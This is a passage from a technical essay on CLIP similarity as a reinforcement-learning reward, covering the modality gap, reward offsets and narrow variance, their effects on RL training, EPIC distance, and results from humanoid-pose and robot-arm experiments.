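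$C$ is the covariance matrix of the image embeddings, a table of how each pair of their 512 coordinates varies together. Neither the text centroid nor the gap appears in the formula. Subtracting the gap vector from every image embedding, without rescaling afterwards, makes the two centroids coincide. With the COCO figures, this raises the similarity of every image to an average sentence by about 0.36. The kneeling humanoid goes from 0.25 to 0.61 and the other states from 0.22 to 0.58, so the difference between them is still 0.03.

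The images' clustering limits the width. Every embedding has length one, so the average squared distance from the centroid, which is also the sum of the variances along all 512 axes, is

$$\mathrm{tr}\, C = 1 - \|\mu_x\|^2$$

When the centroid of the image embeddings is long, the embeddings lie in a tight cone and their total variance is small. Since $g$ has length one, the variance of the reward can't exceed this total, and equals it only if the images vary solely along the goal's direction. The table applies this to the two centroid lengths that Restrepo and colleagues measured and to an invented value between them for the frames of a simulated robot. The last column shows the result if the variance is spread evenly over 512 dimensions.

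| Images | Centroid length | Total variance | Standard deviation of the reward, upper limit | Standard deviation of the reward, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (COCO-QA) | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.032 |
| Frames of one robot (illustrative) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.006 |

Even for photographs of subjects as varied as pizzas and buses, similarities to an arbitrary direction would have a standard deviation of only 0.03. For a set as uniform as the retinal photographs, the standard deviation would be 0.006, a fifth of the difference between kneeling and not kneeling in our example.

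Levi and Gilboa found that real image embeddings spread unevenly. A few coordinates vary much more than the rest, and the coordinates are correlated, so the embeddings form a tilted ellipsoid. On the same set of frames, a goal sentence that points along one of the ellipsoid's long axes therefore gets a wider band of similarities than one that points along a short axis, even if it is the less sensible goal. Levi and Gilboa also found almost no images near the centre of the ellipsoid. Before scaling to length one, the distance from the centroid averaged 7.59 with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so nearly every image is about equally far from the centroid. The reward depends only on the part of an image's offset from the centroid that lies along $g$.

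### Does the gap narrow the band indirectly?

The nearly right angle between images and texts makes the band of similarities wider, not narrower, for a given difference in angle, because a cosine changes fastest at 90 degrees and slowest near 0. In the running example, the kneeling and non-kneeling frames lie 75.5 and 77.3 degrees from the goal sentence, and this difference of 1.8 degrees changes the similarity by 0.03. If the frames lay 10 and 11.8 degrees from the sentence, the same difference would change it by only about 0.006.

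In the globe simulation of Liang and colleagues, the images sat on the equator, and moving the texts towards the pole scaled down every difference in similarity. This looks like a gap narrowing a band, which is harder to reconcile with the formula, but the images varied only within the plane of the equator. A text near the pole points mostly out of that plane, so $g^\top C g$ is small. The texts also crowd together as they approach the pole, which tightens their cone.

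Something similar probably happens in CLIP. The text centroid has a squared length of 0.51, so about half of a typical sentence's squared length comes from a component shared by all sentences. If the images did not vary along that component, only the remaining 0.49 would contribute to the variation in reward, and the reward's standard deviation would be about 0.7 times what it would be if the full length contributed. This loss comes from the tightness of the text cone, so shifting the images towards the texts does not remove it. Shifting the texts changes $g$ and so can change the band's width.

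### What moves the reward from state to state

The variance formula gives the total spread without separating the part that tracks the goal from the part that doesn't. Sharma and Saxena's decomposition of the similarity score goes some way towards this. Let $v$ be the gap direction, scaled to length one. Each embedding has a position along $v$, and that position is the average for its modality plus a deviation of its own. Write $b_x$ and $b_y$ for the average positions of images and texts, and $r_x$ and $r_g$ for the deviations of the current image and the goal sentence. The similarity is then a sum of five terms:

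| Term | Meaning | With a fixed goal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| $b_x b_y$ | Average positions of the two modalities | Constant |
| $b_x r_g$ | The sentence's own deviation | Constant |
| $b_y r_x$ | The image's own deviation | Varies with the state |
| $r_x r_g$ | Both deviations together | Varies with the state |
| $x_\perp \cdot g_\perp$ | Similarity in all other directions | Varies with the state |

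The sum is exact, and in Sharma and Saxena's tests it reproduced every score to within rounding error. For a text-goal reward it simplifies to

$$R(s) = \text{constant} + (b_y + r_g)\, r_x(s) + x_\perp(s) \cdot g_\perp$$

On COCO, images average about +0.39 along the gap direction and texts about -0.43, so the two centroids are 0.82 apart. The product of these averages, -0.17, is the gap direction's contribution to the average similarity. The other directions contribute +0.32, for a total of 0.15. The positive offset in raw CLIP rewards therefore comes from what the two centroids have in common, and the gap makes that offset smaller.

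The image's own deviation $r_x$ adds nuisance variation to the reward along $v$, the direction that separates the modalities. If one frame of the humanoid lies 0.02 further towards the texts than another, perhaps because the camera angle or the lighting changed, its reward rises by 0.43 × 0.02, or about 0.009, although the robot is no closer to kneeling. That is nearly a third of the 0.03 that separates kneeling from everything else. Most sentences have a similar position along $v$, so the same shift raises the frame's similarity to "a humanoid robot standing" or "a bowl of soup" by almost the same amount.

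Sharma and Saxena measured how much of the original ranking each part of the similarity score could reproduce in searches that ranked captions for an image or images for a caption. Ranking images for a caption has the same form as a text-goal reward. The similarity in all directions except the gap direction reproduced 83.5% of the ordering by itself. Adding the term for the candidate's own deviation along the gap direction raised this to 97.9%, so this one direction out of 512 affected roughly one comparison in seven.

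However, deleting the gap direction from the embeddings made these searches less accurate, so a photograph's position along it must carry some information that helps to rank varied photographs. It is unclear whether this is also true of frames of a single robot in a single room, which differ in far fewer ways.

### Conformity

Levi and Gilboa study another property of an image that does not depend on the sentence. They call it conformity and define it as the average cosine similarity between one item and all the others in a representative set, so an unusual image has low conformity. Conformity is almost the same as closeness to the centroid. On COCO, an item's conformity and its cosine similarity to its modality's average had a correlation of 0.9998.

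*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* finds that embeddings of common subjects lie nearer the centroid than those of rare ones, and attributes this to false negatives in CLIP's training batches. A batch often contains several captions that fit a common picture, but the loss treats all but one of them as wrong. Placing common pictures near the centroid makes their similarities to different captions more even, which lowers the penalty from these false negatives.

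This sounds like the nuisance term above, but it differs in a way that matters for rewards. The position of an image along the gap direction is

$$x \cdot v = \frac{x \cdot \mu_x - x \cdot \mu_y}{\|\Delta\|}$$

In the numerator, $x \cdot \mu_x$ is the image's conformity and $x \cdot \mu_y$ is its average similarity to all texts. If both rise by the same amount, the image gains conformity without moving along the gap direction.

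The average similarity to texts is the one that affects the reward directly. We can write the reward as

$$R(s) = x(s) \cdot \mu_y + x(s) \cdot (g - \mu_y)$$

The first term rewards a frame for resembling sentences in general, and it is the same for every goal. The second rewards the frame for resembling the goal sentence more than the average sentence. Conformity and the first term partly rise and fall together because the two centroids share a large component (the one that contributes +0.32 above). Moving a frame along this shared component increases both, while moving it along the gap direction, away from the texts, increases conformity but lowers the reward.

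A robot in a familiar pose, such as standing, could have higher conformity than one in a contorted pose, but we couldn't tell from this which pose gets the higher goal-independent reward. Conformity is a useful warning that CLIP embeds common and rare pictures differently. To measure nuisance variation in a text-goal reward, it is better to compute each frame's average similarity to a large set of unrelated sentences.

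### Measured similarities

COCO's average of about 0.30 for matching pairs is typical of captioned photographs. *Modest-Align* also computed CLIP similarities for the pairs in Conceptual Captions, SBU and Visual Genome. They again clustered around 0.30, and none of the three datasets had a higher mean than COCO. The average over all COCO pairs is about 0.15, so matching pairs score roughly 0.15 higher. In CLIP's training, a match needs about that lead over every mismatch to get 99% of the probability.

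These numbers describe CLIP and may not hold for other models. SigLIP's loss compares each image-text pair's similarity separately with a learned threshold. If every similarity and the threshold rose by 0.1, the loss would stay the same, so this loss doesn't fix the level of the similarities either. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) plotted the cosine similarities of SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, grouped by class and by modality. The two models' distributions were almost identical, even though SigLIP 2 also trains on a task that compares images with images. They conclude that the separation between image and text embeddings is normal for such models and not a sign of damage from training on image-text pairs alone.

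Some published scores are rescaled cosines. CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues proposed in 2021 for grading image captions, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and replaces negative values with 0. They chose 2.5 because the cosines they observed ran from about 0 to about 0.4, and this stretches that range to about 0 to 1. The rescaling multiplies the band's width and its level by the same factor. The humanoid's 0.25 and 0.22 become 0.625 and 0.55, and the second is still 88% of the first.

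Researchers also use the name CLIPScore for the plain cosine. In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning, with CLIPScore as one of several rewards. Before training, the generator's average score was 0.271 on prompts that ask for written text in the image and 0.240 on prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. These look like plain cosines, because if they included the factor of 2.5, the underlying similarities would be about 0.1, lower than for unrelated pairs in COCO.

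Reinforcement learning that explicitly rewarded this similarity raised the two averages by only about 0.05 or 0.06, to 0.32 and 0.30.

Rewarding an image generator for matching its prompt resembles the text-goal reward, since both compare many images with one fixed sentence. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the variance of CLIP scores among images made from one prompt as extremely small. It reports the same for HPS-v2.1, a scorer trained on people's preferences between images. The paper attributes this to the models giving very similar scores to images with similar content and missing the subtle differences between them. The variance formula also predicts a small variance for images whose embeddings lie close together.

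Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much CLIPScores vary. They measured how much the generator's distribution of images would change if each image became more or less likely in proportion to its score. On the generator's own images, the Rényi divergence of order 2 for CLIPScore was 0.016, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13% of the mean, or roughly 0.03. When they instead used images from a stronger generator, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, the result was 0.245. Their estimate in that case reduces to the logarithm of a ratio of average scores, so the stronger generator's images scored about 28% higher on average, or around 0.35.

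A standard deviation of 0.03 is as large as the whole difference between kneeling and not kneeling in our example. The band is probably even narrower for frames of a simulated robot, because consecutive frames usually differ only in the position of its limbs, while images generated from one prompt can differ in composition, background and style.

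## What an offset and a small range do to a reinforcement learner

In the running example, the reward is 0.22 in ordinary states and 0.25 when the humanoid kneels, so the agent receives a large offset and a signal of only 0.03. In theory, neither the offset nor the signal's small size changes the best policy, as long as the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. But in many environments it can, and real learning algorithms have other terms that compete with a small signal.

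### Why a constant or a scale factor is usually harmless

Suppose every episode lasts $T$ steps, whatever the agent does. Multiply each reward by a positive number $k$ and add a constant $b$. The return becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t (k r_t + b) = k\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term is the same for every policy, and multiplying by a positive $k$ doesn't change which policy is best. If episodes never end, the last term becomes $b/(1-\gamma)$, and the argument still holds. So a robot that stands still collects 88% of the return of one that kneels, but kneeling is still the best policy. Subtracting 0.22 from every reward would reduce the standing robot's return to 0 without changing the best policy.

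Constant shifts are one kind of harmless reward change called potential-based shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes this shaping as adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Over a long run these additions cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Setting $\Phi$ to $-b/(1-\gamma)$ in every state adds exactly $b$ per step.

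### Episodes that end at success or failure

Suppose the episode ends when the robot kneels, or after 500 steps if it never does. Without discounting, a robot that never kneels collects 500 × 0.22 = 110, while one that kneels at step 50 collects about 11. The offset therefore rewards the agent for delaying success as long as it can. Subtracting 0.25 from every reward reverses the order, because each step before success then gives a reward of −0.03.

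| Setting | Never kneels | Kneels at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Success ends the episode, raw reward | 110 | 11 |
| Success ends the episode, 0.25 subtracted | -15 | -1.5 |
| Episode runs on with the robot kneeling, raw reward | 110 | 124 |
| Episode runs on with the robot kneeling, 0.25 subtracted | -15 | -1.5 |

Discounting weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the returns under the raw reward are 21.9 for never kneeling and 8.7 for kneeling at step 50. A bonus for success would also work, but it would have to be larger than 99 without discounting, far more than the usual reward of 1.

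Subtracting a constant backfires if episodes also end at failure. If the environment stops when the robot falls over and the constant is 0.25, falling at step 10 gives a total reward of −0.3. That is better than still kneeling at step 50, so the agent learns to fall. With the raw reward, the robot has a reason to stay upright whether or not it understands the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues saw this problem in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the episode normally ends when the pole drops. Any positive reward would have solved the task, even one unrelated to the goal sentence, so they removed the early ending. They did the same in MountainCar, where a car must reach a hilltop, and held the car at the goal once it arrived. These setups correspond to the third row of the table, where the raw reward gives the right order.

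Automatic corrections can cause the same kind of damage. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid world with a reward of -1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest path, but if the learner subtracts the average reward, every reward becomes 0 and all policies are equally good.

What happens after an episode ends also affects what an agent learns. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to run forward under two rules. The first counted only the rewards before a fall. The second subtracted 10 points for each fall, then restarted the robot and kept counting its rewards. Over 10,000 steps, the policy that Soft Actor-Critic learned under the first rule fell about once and averaged a reward of 6.2 per step, while the policy it learned under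 the second fell about 164 times and averaged 8.0.

A plain time limit ends every episode at the same step, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can still make learning harder. If the learner treats the limit as a true ending, with no reward to come, then at $\gamma$ = 0.99 the offset adds 21.9 to the expected return with 500 steps left, but only 2.1 with 10 steps left. Two identical frames of a standing robot can therefore have very different values, and the learner can't tell from the picture which applies. By comparison, kneeling for the whole episode adds only 3. If the learner instead treats the limit as an interruption and adds its estimate of the future return, the offset adds 22 no matter how many steps are left.

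### Success thresholds reused across goals

Some designs convert the similarity into a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The offset then matters even in fixed-length episodes, because it affects which states exceed the threshold. If similarities within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, 93% of the kneeling frames and 7% of the others exceed a threshold of 0.235.

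The previous section showed that the offset depends on the goal sentence. If a different sentence raised all the similarities by 0.02, the same threshold would accept 69% of the frames that don't show the goal. If it lowered them all by 0.02, the threshold would reject 69% of the frames that do show it. The two sentences separate their goals equally well, but each needs its own threshold.

### Learning a large constant plus a small signal

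Deep Q-Networks and Soft Actor-Critic both learn a value function, a network that estimates the return the agent can expect after each action. Naik and colleagues start from an old result that splits a value into a constant and a part that depends on the state:

$$v(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v(s) + e(s)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward per step, $\tilde v(s)$ measures how much better or worse than average it is to start from $s$, and the error $e(s)$ vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The agent only needs $\tilde v$ to choose actions. An offset of $b$ adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the constant term and does not change the others.

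For the humanoid, an offset of 0.22 adds 22 to every value at $\gamma$ = 0.99. One extra step of kneeling changes the return by 0.03, so the network must resolve differences of about one part in 700 of its output. At $\gamma$ = 0.95, the discount Rocamonde and colleagues used for their humanoid, the offset adds only 4.4.

A neural network's bias weights can represent a constant offset, but Naik and colleagues point out that they are trained together with all the other weights and don't in general settle at $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. They instead estimate the average reward separately and subtract it, which they call reward centring. In a test where an agent accepts or rejects jobs arriving in a queue, the values learned at $\gamma$ = 0.99 had a typical size of 268 without centring and 0.42 with it. They also added constants between -8 and 8 to every reward. The speed of ordinary Q-learning changed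 substantially with the constant, while the centred version learned at about the same speed each time.

Wan and colleagues tested larger networks by adding 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks without time limits, where the shift should change nothing. They measured how much of its advantage over random actions each algorithm lost. In the running humanoid task, PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, lost 46%, and Soft Actor-Critic, which ended up worse than random, lost 114%. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the losses ranged from 55% to 96%. Subtracting 100 had similar effects, and reward centring removed the damage.

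Soft Actor-Critic earned only 4 to 13 per step in the tasks where the robots ran forward, so an offset of 100 was about 8 to 24 times the useful reward. In the kneeling example, the offset is about 7 times the signal. The comparison is imperfect because the network's outputs start near 0 and have to rise to 10,000 in Wan's experiment, but only to 22 in the kneeling example. A raw text-goal reward should therefore slow learning, but it probably won't cause failures as severe as those in Wan's experiment.

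The sign of the offset also affects exploration. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that shifting the reward is equivalent to changing the network's initial values. Suppose all estimates start near 0 and every reward is about 0.22. After the agent tries an action, its estimate rises above 0, while the estimates of untried actions stay near 0, so the agent prefers what it has already tried, even if it was poor. With a negative offset, estimates fall when the agent tries an action, and untried ones look better. (A network also changes its estimates for similar actions, which softens both effects.)

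Sun, Han and colleagues found that subtracting 0.5 from every reward helped Deep Q-Networks on MountainCar and four maze-like tasks. Adding a curiosity bonus, a positive reward for unfamiliar states, to Deep Q-Networks made exploration worse than no bonus, but shifting the bonus below 0 made exploration better. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to tune a genetic algorithm, draws on the same idea to get agents out of poor solutions. A raw text-goal reward is positive at nearly every step, so it tends to discourage exploration in this kind of learner. Sun, Han and colleagues used shifts of only 0.5 to 1.5, which can help even though subtracting 100 did harm.

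### The entropy bonus in Soft Actor-Critic

Soft Actor-Critic encourages exploration by adding $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choice of action is, to each step's reward. The best policy under this objective picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including later entropy bonuses. A constant added to every $Q$ cancels, as it does in CLIP's loss. The scale of the rewards does affect which policy is best, because multiplying all rewards by $k$ has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\alpha$ by $k$.

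Rocamonde and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for MountainCar. At that setting, an action with a value 0.03 higher than its alternative's is only 1.35 times as probable. If an action determined whether the robot would kneel from then on, its value would be 0.6 higher at $\gamma$ = 0.95, making it about 400 times as probable, but few single actions have that much effect.

The entropy bonus can also outweigh the reward for the goal. The simulated humanoid has 17 motors. If the policy adds Gaussian noise to each motor's command, raising the standard deviation by 1.8% on every motor increases the entropy by about 0.3. This adds 0.03 per step to the bonus, as much as the reward for kneeling. If holding the pose required halving the standard deviation on every motor, kneeling would reduce the bonus by about 1.2 per step, nearly 40 times the reward it adds.

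Many implementations avoid this by adjusting $\alpha$ during training until the entropy reaches a chosen target. If reward differences are small, $\alpha$ falls to match, and the scale of the reward stops mattering in the long run. The scale can still matter early in training, because if $\alpha$ starts at 1, a reward difference of 0.03 has almost no influence on the policy until $\alpha$ has dropped a long way.

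### The weight that mixes similarity with a task reward

Another common design keeps a sparse task reward, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and adds the similarity as a hint:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \rho\, r_{\text{similarity}}$$

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this formula for simulated robot-arm tasks, with a weight $\rho$ of 0.05. It also tested different weights for opening a drawer and pressing a button. Large weights usually did poorly because the inaccurate similarity reward distracted the agent from the task. Small ones could slow learning or make it less consistent.

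Whether a weight $\rho$ on the similarity reward is large depends on the width of the similarity band. Suppose the arm can hover in a position that looks like success and scores 0.03 above other states. Over 100 steps, without discounting, hovering earns an extra $3\rho$. With a weight of 0.05 this is 0.15, well below a one-time success reward of 1, but with a weight of 1 it is 3, so hovering earns more than finishing. If another goal's similarities were spread three times as widely, the same weight would triple the extra reward for hovering. Multiplying the similarity by a constant is the same as changing $\rho$, so stretching a narrow band helps here only if $\rho$ has not already been tuned.

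The offset matters again if success ends the episode. At a weight of 0.05, an offset of 0.22 adds 0.011 to the reward at each step, or about 5 over 450 steps, which is also more than the success reward. Fu and colleagues subtract 1 from the task reward at every step. Each step before success then gives a reward of about -0.99, even with the similarity added, so the agent no longer gains by delaying success.

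### EPIC distance

To compare rewards without training an agent on each one, we need a measure that ignores harmless differences. Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, for this purpose. It has two steps. The first removes potential-based shaping by converting each reward $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

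The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. If someone has shaped the reward with a potential $\Phi$, the first two terms in the brackets cancel the contributions of $\Phi(s')$ and $\Phi(s)$, and the third removes any constant that remains. The second step computes the Pearson correlation between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

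$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \text{corr}}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A text-goal reward depends only on the new state, so its standard form is the reward minus its average, which can be computed from ordinary frames. This avoids a weakness that *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out, that converting a learned reward to the standard form can mean evaluating it on transitions unlike any in its training data.

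Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from training on the wrong reward. If $R_A$ is the true reward, the return lost by using the best policy for $R_B$ is at most $16K\,\|R_A\|_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}/(1-\gamma)$. $K$ is at least 1 and grows when the sample poorly covers the transitions that the best policies make. For a true reward of 1 in half the states and 0 in the rest, with $\gamma$ = 0.95 and $K$ = 1, the bound is about 226 times the distance. The largest possible return is 20, so the bound is uninformative for any distance above about 0.09. A large distance doesn't guarantee a large loss either. If the agent's actions have no effect on what happens, training on even a terrible reward loses no return.

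EPIC distance also ignores offsets even when they do harm. Shifting a reward can change the best policy when success ends the episode, although *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes shifting, scaling and shaping as changes that preserve it. A reward of exactly 0.25 for kneeling and 0.22 for everything else has an EPIC distance of 0 from the ideal reward, yet a robot trained on it learns to stall.

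### Separation matters more than width

For tasks whose true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, Rocamonde and colleagues derive a simple formula for the correlation. Let $p$ be the share of sampled states that are goal states, $m_1$ and $m_0$ the average similarity in goal and other states, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the similarity over all states. Then

$$\text{corr} = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,(m_1 - m_0), \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_w^2 + p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)^2$$

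The second equation splits the variance into the nuisance variation within each group, with spread $\sigma_w$ (assumed equal for both groups), and the difference between the groups. In the table, half the states are goal states.

| Average similarity, goal / other | Spread within each group | Spread of all rewards | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
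| 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 2.5 / 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.29 |

The narrowest band in the table gives a much better reward than the two bands just above it. Multiplying that band by ten, as in the last row, changes neither the correlation nor the distance. The quality of the reward depends on the separation between the groups relative to the nuisance variation, so it can't be judged from the width of the band alone. That separation is 0.3, 1 and 3 standard deviations in the first three rows.

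The distance also depends on the mix of states. If only 5% of the states were goal states, the reward in the third row would have a correlation of 0.55 and a distance of 0.48. Rocamonde and colleagues collected frames from every saved version of one training run's policy, and one author labelled each frame as kneeling or not. On those frames, the distance fell steadily as the CLIP models got larger, but the robot learned to kneel only with the largest of the four. A lower distance means a better reward, but we can't tell from the distance alone whether a reward is good enough to train a policy.

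It also matters whether the agent can control the nuisance variation. If random flicker in the picture changes each frame's similarity independently by about 0.03, the changes mostly cancel over 100 steps. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.3, while kneeling throughout adds 3. Flicker slows learning but doesn't change the best policy. If the variation comes from the robot's own pose, the agent can find a pose that scores 0.28 without kneeling and stay in it. EPIC distance can be the same in both cases, because it compares rewards over a fixed sample of states, while the agent searches for the highest-scoring ones.

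Fu and colleagues found high scores of this kind in a robot-arm task. They plotted the similarity reward over 50 runs of an expert policy and 50 runs of a partly trained policy that never completed the task. The two sets of curves overlapped heavily, and some of the failing policy's states scored at least as high as the expert's final, successful state.

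## What raw similarity rewards did in experiments

Agents trained on raw text-goal rewards have learned to balance poles and to put a simulated humanoid in the lotus position, but have failed to close a drawer. All of these rewards came from CLIP or a closely related model, so the modality gap was almost certainly present in the successes as well as the failures. To find out what made the difference, we need comparisons that change one thing at a time, such as the images, the encoder or the kind of goal.

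### Poles and hills

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, trained an agent with the plain dot product of CLIP's image and text features as its only reward. One of their tasks was the double inverted pendulum, in which a cart has to keep two linked poles upright. With the text "inverted pendulum", the dot product rose as the pendulum came closer to vertical from either side. Over three training runs, the agent did slightly better than one trained on the task's own reward, which is a bonus for staying up minus penalties for distance and speed. The researchers attribute this to chance. They suspect that the built-in reward works better for an agent given the exact state than for one given images.

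The standard version of this task ends the episode when the poles drop. If Mahmoudieh and colleagues kept that rule, the positive offset may have helped, as it would in ordinary CartPole. But a positive reward alone seems not to have been enough, because their curiosity baseline, whose bonus is normally also positive at every step, had some trouble with the pendulum.

CartPole is a cleaner test when episodes don't end early. Rocamonde and colleagues used 200-step episodes and the goal "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". The similarity peaked when the pole was upright. They also tested a correction that uses a second prompt, and the trained agents succeeded 100% of the time at most correction strengths. The correction hardly changed the reward curve for this task, so the raw similarity was probably good enough.

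In the standard version of MountainCar, by contrast, which is a very plain drawing of a car and a hill, no agent learned the task. The similarity was highest in roughly the right place but uneven along the way. Rocamonde and colleagues then put realistic textures on the car and the mountain, and agents reached the top 100% of the time at most strengths of the correction, which also made the reward curve much smoother.

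Both versions of MountainCar used the same goal sentence and encoders, so the text embedding was the same. The new textures could have shifted the offset, but that would not have changed the best policy because episodes did not end early. The textures most likely helped because CLIP could more reliably tell a car on a peak from a car on a slope when the image looked like a photograph.

### Eight humanoid poses

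In their main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues used the humanoid from our running example, with the raw similarity as the reward. They trained with Soft Actor-Critic for 10 million steps in 100-step episodes, four times per task. The CLIP model was ViT-bigG-14, the largest public one at the time. For each task, they took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward, and one of them watched 100 of its episodes. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The goal sentences all begin with "a humanoid robot" and are the first ones the researchers tried.

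| Pose | Rest of the goal sentence | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| Standing | "standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| One leg | "standing up on one leg" | 0% |
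| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

Choosing the policy by its CLIP reward makes the five perfect scores more convincing, because a policy that earned a high reward without doing the task would have been chosen. But the scores come from the best of four runs, so they don't show how a typical run performs.

The offset probably didn't cause the three failures. The sentences are so alike that their embeddings probably lie close together, which should have given all eight rewards a similar offset. The failed poses are all variations on standing. A robot that is just standing already fits most of "standing up, with its arms crossed", and only a few pixels around the chest would add to its score. Raising both arms changes the robot's whole outline, which may be why that variation worked. Rocamonde and colleagues similarly conjecture that CLIP can't separate such subtle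 differences in body pose. They think standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the humanoid has round feet, so the 0% result for that pose may have nothing to do with the reward.

They also tested the pictures separately, on the kneeling task:

| Textures | Camera | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original, moving with the robot | 36% |
| More realistic | Original, moving with the robot | 91% |
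| More realistic | Fixed, pointing slightly down at the robot | 100% |

Repainting the robot and its surroundings raised the success rate by 55 percentage points. As in MountainCar, the sentence and the encoders stayed the same, so the text embedding did not change. We can't tell from the success rates how the new textures changed the similarities. The textures may have moved kneeling frames further from the others, reduced the nuisance variation, or both.

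### Why model size matters

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task with four encoders, training two policies for each. The policies trained with the three smaller encoders, RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, had a 0% success rate, while those trained with ViT-bigG-14 reached 100%. The EPIC distance between the rewards and human labels fell much more smoothly as the encoders grew, almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

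A better offset or a wider range of rewards can't have caused the fall in EPIC distance, because the metric is unaffected by both. The larger encoders must therefore have separated kneeling frames from the others by more standard deviations. Rocamonde and colleagues also plotted histograms of each encoder's rewards, standardised to remove offset and scale, and the two groups were still farther apart for larger models.

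This argument rules out only the offset that the gap helps to set. The gap can also do harm through nuisance variation along the gap direction, which would raise the EPIC distance. Rocamonde and colleagues didn't measure the gap in their four models, so this effect may be smaller in the largest one.

The argument also applies better to the distances than to the success rates. All humanoid runs used the same learning settings, which the researchers tuned in preliminary experiments on kneeling. If they used the largest model for tuning, the settings would have suited its reward scale better than the others'. I expect this would slow learning with a small encoder but not explain three complete failures, though the experiment doesn't test that.

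The labelled frames came from policies trained on the largest model's rewards. They probably include few of the states that a smaller model would wrongly score highly, because an agent seeks those out only when it trains on the smaller model's rewards. The smaller models' rewards may therefore be worse for training than their EPIC distances suggest, which would help to explain why success jumped from 0% to 100% while the distance changed smoothly. The encoders also differed in training data as well as size. OpenAI trained RN50 on its own image-text pairs, while the other three were trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset.

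### Robot arms

Robot-arm tasks often depend on where objects are relative to one another. Mahmoudieh and colleagues tried three such tasks: pushing one puck close to another, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing the yellow block to the right of the red one. Raw similarity, the dot product that had worked for the pendulum, failed at all three.

For the text "yellow object close to a blue object", the dot product rose over a series of images as the blue object moved towards the yellow one, then dipped in the image where they were closest. An agent that follows this reward would probably stop just short of the goal. Subtracting a constant or stretching the scale would leave the dip where it is.

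CLIP could find the objects. When the text was "red block", a method for tracing which parts of an image drive the score highlighted the red block. Mahmoudieh and colleagues conclude that CLIP recognises what is in a picture but not how the objects are arranged. They trained a new model on images with automatically written captions about position and turned its output into a reward of 0 or 1. This reward matched one that had access to the objects' true positions. Because they changed both how well the model handled spatial words and the form of the reward, we can't tell how much each change contributed. But the dip in the raw curve suggests that better spatial understanding was necessary.

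Fu and colleagues ran experiments on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm, with a sparse task reward. They trained Soft Actor-Critic five times per task, for a million steps each time. Most runs computed the similarity with LIV, an image-text encoder designed for robot control, and one condition was repeated with CLIP. The table gives success rates in percent.

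| Task | Task reward only | Similarity only | Task reward + LIV similarity | Task reward + CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a door | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
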